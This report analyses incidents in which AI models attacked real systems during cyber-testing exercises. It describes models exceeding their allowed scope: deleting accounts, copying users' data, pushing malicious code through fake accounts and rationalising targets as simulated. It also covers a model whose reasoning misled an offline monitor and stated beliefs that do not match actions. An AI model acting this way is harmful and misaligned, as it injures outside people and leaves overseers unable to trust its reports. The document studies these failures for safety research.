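Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when told its answers would stay private (27 per cent, compared with 13 per cent of its ordinary answers). When it admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56 per cent of these cases, it withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7 per cent. In one exchange, it put the probability that its target was real at 5 per cent. Asked why it was going ahead, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent, although it had received no new evidence. Either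 at least one of these answers misreported what it believed, or it had no settled belief to report.

### What changed its behaviour

Replay tests don't depend on the model's account of itself. Anthropic edited the transcript at the point just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, then replayed it from there. With added signs that the network was real, the model said it might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent. The share in which it kept acting outside the practice network stayed at about 45 per cent. In one replay, it wrote that the registry looked like the real one or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

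Anthropic then added a line stating that the registry was a live system on the public internet, not a replica. Mythos 5 never continued with its original approach in these replays, but in 22 per cent of them it looked for a simulated registry where it could publish the package instead.

The results suggest that Mythos 5 had some concern about real harm, but not enough to stop when it was unsure. How sure it had to be that the target was real before stopping depends on how bad it considered the harm. If it counted the harm as 20 times the gain, it should have stopped once its credence passed 0.05, but if it counted the harm as only twice the gain, it would have carried on until its credence reached 0.5. The replays don't distinguish these cases, because "this might be real" could express a credence of 0.04 or 0.4. An agent with the lower credence might be badly mistaken, while one with the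 higher credence would be knowingly risking harm to other people's systems.

The model's tendency to continue what it was already doing also contributed. In replays, it stopped 90 per cent of the time when a reminder of the task's limits came immediately before its next action, but 55 per cent of the time when a single turn came between them. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects that this tendency may also have influenced how the model interpreted new evidence.

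### Doubts in the activations

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in English, to look for doubts that Mythos 5 hadn't written down. In 234 actions, the model's text explicitly called the environment simulated. For 44 of these (19 per cent), the descriptions included a signal that the environment was real, although nothing in the nearby text raised that possibility. For example, when the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, the description referred to a real page having loaded.

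A second tool, the T-lens, measured how closely activations resembled those that usually come before a given word. Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" registered at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences describing the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2 per cent in matched sentences.

Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence of hidden doubt. Even an accurate description may be ambiguous, since "a real payment page" might mean that the page belongs to a real company or just that it loaded properly. The 19 per cent figure would be more informative alongside the equivalent figure for a run on a network that really was simulated. If "real" appeared just as often there, it would not indicate doubt.

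The descriptions also sometimes suggested that Mythos 5 was rationalising. Anthropic found a stable signal of rationalising in 103 of 2,430 answers (4 per cent) in which the model said that its actions were harmless and its environment simulated. One description referred to "building a justification for continuing", but the model was writing out an argument that would allow it to continue, so the description may only have summarised the text.

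### How the reasoning misled a monitor

Anthropic tested whether its existing safeguards would have caught the incidents. One was an offline monitor, which uses a language model to review transcripts afterwards. It flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated and the activity was therefore permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the commands and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

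Removing the reasoning doesn't always help. With the reasoning included, the same monitor would have caught the internal research model, because that model eventually wrote that it had done harm. Without the model's reasoning, the monitor flagged nothing, perhaps because the harm was hard to recognise from the commands alone. An operator could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and investigate any disagreement.

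Other safeguards check commands as the model issues them. The automatic check in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's during the incidents, but only 7 per cent of the research model's. Anthropic had set up this check not to block ordinary capture-the-flag work, and the research model's run looked unusually similar to that work. Anthropic's newer live monitors, built to detect models leaving their test environments, reliably caught all three incidents.

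### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Opus 4.7 attacked its practice target for about 1,800 actions before it found the real company online. In the most aggressive of its four runs, it downloaded all the users' email addresses, deleted an account and retrieved users' chat histories. In its reasoning, it described the site and the users in the database as real. When Anthropic paused the run and asked, Opus 4.7 said in 89 per cent of its answers that the company was real, but it also said in 75 per cent that it was authorised to access the system. The explanation it favoured most was that the organisers had made an arrangement with a real company.

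Anthropic therefore tested the two beliefs separately.

| Edit to the transcript | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted on the company's system |
|---|---|
| None | About 69% |
| Registration record showing that the business was years old | About 67% |
| Notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted | About 23% |
| Message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The registration record made little difference because Opus 4.7 already thought the company was real. The notice made a large difference, and in nearly all the remaining cases the model only read pages or data. An investigator would expect this pattern if the attack depended on a false belief about permission.

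A notice denying access is also an instruction, so the model may have obeyed it without changing its beliefs. Anthropic could separate obedience from a change in belief by adding a fact that implied there was no permission without prohibiting anything, such as a list of the exercise's partners that omitted the company.

Opus 4.7 had done almost nothing to find out whether it had permission. When Anthropic replayed important moments, only 1.5 per cent of the replays contained reasoning that questioned who owned the system or whether the model was allowed to attack it. When Anthropic asked who exactly had authorised the model, and whether that covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that it had no permission, even though the question was only more specific and gave it no new evidence.

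### The research model that stopped

The internal research model's practice target was set to run for only 24 hours and shut down during the exercise. Once the model had reached the internet, it ran tests to find out whether the internet was real, which Mythos 5 never did. It reasoned about the question for roughly 50,000 tokens, then concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It took nearby systems for other competitors' targets.

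The model's evidence was mixed. Security certificates were genuine, but some replies arrived implausibly fast. During the run, the model classified 31 per cent of the evidence as signs of a real internet and 38 per cent as signs of a simulation. Copies of the model that saw each piece of evidence separately classified 66 per cent as signs of a real internet. When Anthropic replayed the whole investigation, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75 per cent of the time. It was more candid than Mythos 5 about its mistake. When asked whether it had treated the evidence in a biased way, it always agreed at least partly, and in 28 per cent of its answers it changed its conclusion and said the internet was real.

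In July, Anthropic had treated this model's decision to stop as an encouraging sign. But when Anthropic replayed the run from the moment the model recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays. If the model had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in each set of ten actions, its chance of stopping within 100 actions would be 1 − 0.945¹⁰, or about 43 per cent. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is more likely.

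The model's beliefs still affected what it did. When Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, the model never backed off. When Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, it always backed off, compared with 14 per cent of the time for a neutral opening. This shows that the model would usually have stopped if it had concluded that the situation was real, but it seldom drew that conclusion from the evidence.

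Anthropic also replayed the incident with an added instruction that the model could end a broken exercise without penalty if it gave a valid reason. When replayed from the point where its target shut down, the model always ended the exercise within four turns. Ten turns after it started deliberating about the internet, it had done so in 40 per cent of replays. An agent indifferent to its surroundings might also stop if given an easy way to do so, so this is only modest evidence of concern for others. It is better evidence that the lack of any way to stop helped to cause the incident.

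After accidentally making its practice target unreachable, the early version of Opus 4.6 also tried to abandon the exercise, but the command didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run. It eventually took control of an outside organisation's machine and read one person's private information. In its reasoning, it never described the environment as simulated, but it referred to its targets as part of the exercise in 87 per cent of passages and raised the possibility that they were unrelated to it in 1 per cent. When asked, it always said it was authorised. Anthropic had not yet studied this incident in as much depth as the others.

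### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

In July 2026, Mythos 5 also attacked people outside an exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) points out that this time the internet connection was deliberate. Such access was then standard in the institute's cyber tests. Nobody had falsely told the model that it was cut off from the internet. Its task named three practice networks as targets and excluded some machines, but didn't mention outside people.

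Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633*, agents took 19 such actions in these tests, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted a malicious change to a stranger's software project, created fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 told the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair". The maintainer refused the change, and *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (iTnews) reports that the institute found no resulting harm.

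The institute and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). This judgement depends partly on what Mythos 5 believed. It had called the people it targeted "personas". If it sincerely believed the maintainer was a character in the exercise, the fake accounts were closer to play-acting than to an attempt to deceive a person.

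Järviniemi and colleagues tested this explanation for the institute. They ran the replays described earlier from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious change. The software's summary of the model's earlier work described real people as personas, so the model read its own false assumption as an established fact whenever it resumed from the summary. They replaced such wording with neutral terms, then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise and that the attack would affect real people. At each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, they let 25 copies continue the task and questioned other copies.

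With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 clarifications, all 25 working copies continued the attack. When the investigators added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", 3 of 25 still continued it.

Five other models (Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. Of the seven models in the main comparison, only Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. When the investigators instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what the models said and what they did in only three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

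This result seems to fit an agent that knows the facts and doesn't care, but the edited summary still listed the attack among the model's next steps, so the working copies received both a plan to attack and reasons not to. The question also drew attention to harm, which working copies often never considered. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of attacks involved any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A working copy may have had the information without using it, like the maze agent that reported a wall and then walked into it. Under the working definition in the first section, such an agent doesn't fully believe that it will harm someone, because that supposed belief isn't guiding its choices.

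### Bad arguments in one direction

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined why Mythos 5 said that the maintainer was simulated, and listed 15 kinds of argument that they judged clearly invalid. Most often, the model concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent planted by the organisers because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but human programmers who use Claude keep such files too. It also argued that an exercise must have a solution, that the attack on the maintainer was the only one left, and that the maintainer must therefore be part of the exercise. This argument is circular because it assumes that the attack was the intended solution.

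Every invalid argument the investigators found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. If it had been careless, some of its errors should have supported the conclusion that the maintainer was real. The investigators' list may exaggerate this imbalance, because they compiled it from responses they had already seen, in which arguments for a simulation may have been much more common.

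The investigators therefore followed 25 attacks turn by turn, all starting with the full set of clarifications. As Mythos 5 continued, it stated more often that the maintainer was simulated and gave more invalid arguments. Opus 5 reviewed the evidence that had arrived in the meantime, and judged that it counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs and for a link in only one. Mythos 5's stated belief was moving away from the evidence and towards whatever would make its actions acceptable. This is the best evidence of biased reasoning in either investigation, though it relies on one language model's assessment of the evidence available to another.

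The cause of the bias is less clear. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may favour models that reach conclusions useful for finishing the task, true or not, but they had no access to the training records. Anthropic, which had access, found milder forms of biased reasoning in about 2 to 4 per cent of training episodes. In the most common form, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check whether it had broken an instruction. The rate didn't rise during training, so Anthropic doubts that training directly rewarded such reasoning.

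Anthropic also found a rarer pattern, in about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes. The model justified reckless or dishonest acts, such as using a colleague's credit card, by saying that the environment was only a simulation, which was true in training. Because many training environments are simulations, a model may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure, and this assumption becomes a false belief when the model is used on a real system. This would explain why Mythos 5 expected a simulation, but not why it thought a simulation made such acts acceptable.

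### Are newer models better, or better at spotting tests?

Both organisations built simulated exercises to measure how common this conduct is. The institute ran 100 scenarios and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Anthropic counted a wider range of severely harmful acts, including faking an identity, and used an automated tester that tried to provoke them. The figures in the two columns are therefore not directly comparable.

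| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (UK AISI) | Any severely harmful act (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | – |

A low attack rate doesn't always indicate restraint. Järviniemi and colleagues found that when Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't attack, their reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, while the other models' reasoning mainly described the attack as harmful or out of scope. Opus 4.8 also ran out of room for its transcript in 153 of 200 runs, so its rate might have been higher in longer tests.

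Newer Claude models did much better on both measures, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about why. Anthropic bases its case for improved training partly on a September experiment, in which it took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and gave it more exercises designed to teach it appropriate limits. Some of these exercises set an impossible task and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The model's average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The released Mythos 5 scored 4.1. Anthropic had left early versions of these exercises out of the released model's training, which it now thinks was a mistake.

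The institute thinks newer models may mainly have become better at recognising alignment tests. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in only 2 per cent of the institute's runs, judging by its reasoning, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. The newer models may behave well because they suspect that someone is checking whether they will attack. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for measuring how often its models recognise tests but saying little about how this changes their behaviour. On Anthropic's measure, awareness of being tested influenced a choice in 32 per cent of audit transcripts for Opus 5 and 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2.

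The training experiment supports Anthropic's explanation for biased reasoning, but it also relied on simulated tests, so it doesn't rule out the institute's explanation. A model that suspects its targets are fake may attack more freely, while one that suspects its conduct is being judged may hold back. In every severely harmful run by Mythos 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's exercises, the model stated a belief that at least part of the situation was fake. Those beliefs were correct, so the runs don't show what the models would do if they mistook a real system for a fake one.

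Models also mistake real work for a simulation outside security exercises. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its models indicated that they thought they were in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of internal traffic from real work. They recommend that testers take harmful conduct seriously even when a model says its environment is simulated. They are also sharing their transcripts with METR for independent review.

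### A verdict on each model

The early version of Opus 4.6 is best classified, provisionally, as acting on a false belief that its targets belonged to the exercise. It consistently said they did, and it repeatedly tried to stop. But this classification rests on the model's reasoning and answers, the kind of evidence that misled Anthropic in July. The model also noted at one point that the machines might be unrelated to its challenge, then attacked one. Replays with clearer evidence of who owned the machines could change the classification.

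Opus 4.7 also acted mainly on a false belief, in this case that it had permission. It knew that the company was real, and evidence that it lacked permission sharply reduced its attacks. It was reckless not to check, because it was deleting and copying real people's data. The best argument for disregard is that one specific question was enough to make the model admit that nobody had authorised it, so it may never have cared much whether anyone had.

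The internal research model showed signs of both false belief and disregard. It investigated whether the internet was real, reached a false conclusion through biased reasoning, and always backed off in replays that began by stating that the situation was real. But it usually continued after seeing a real company's name. This may still fit false belief, since a company's name is weak evidence to an agent convinced that it is inside a replica of the whole internet. A possible sign of disregard is that in 210 of 225 answers, the model said it wouldn't proceed against a real target and then carried on, usually after arguing that the current target was simulated.

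Mythos 5's conduct in the PyPI incident also combined false belief and disregard, with more disregard. It chose its plan at a time when it usually acknowledged possible harm to real systems, never tested its assumption systematically, and continued at the same rate as the evidence against it grew stronger. The main argument for an innocent mistake is that its instructions were false, and that it abandoned its original route whenever someone told it plainly that the registry was real, which a model wholly indifferent to real harm would have had no reason to do.

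In the institute's incident, the evidence of disregard is even stronger. Nobody had told Mythos 5 that it was offline, and all 25 copies carried on after 16 clarifications that their target was a real person outside the exercise. But 22 of 25 stopped when the summary included an explicit instruction not to attack, and the other summaries still contained the plan. Mythos 5 may have been following that plan without considering what it knew about the maintainer. If so, an operator would need to make the model consider the harm before it acts, since giving it more facts about the maintainer made no difference.
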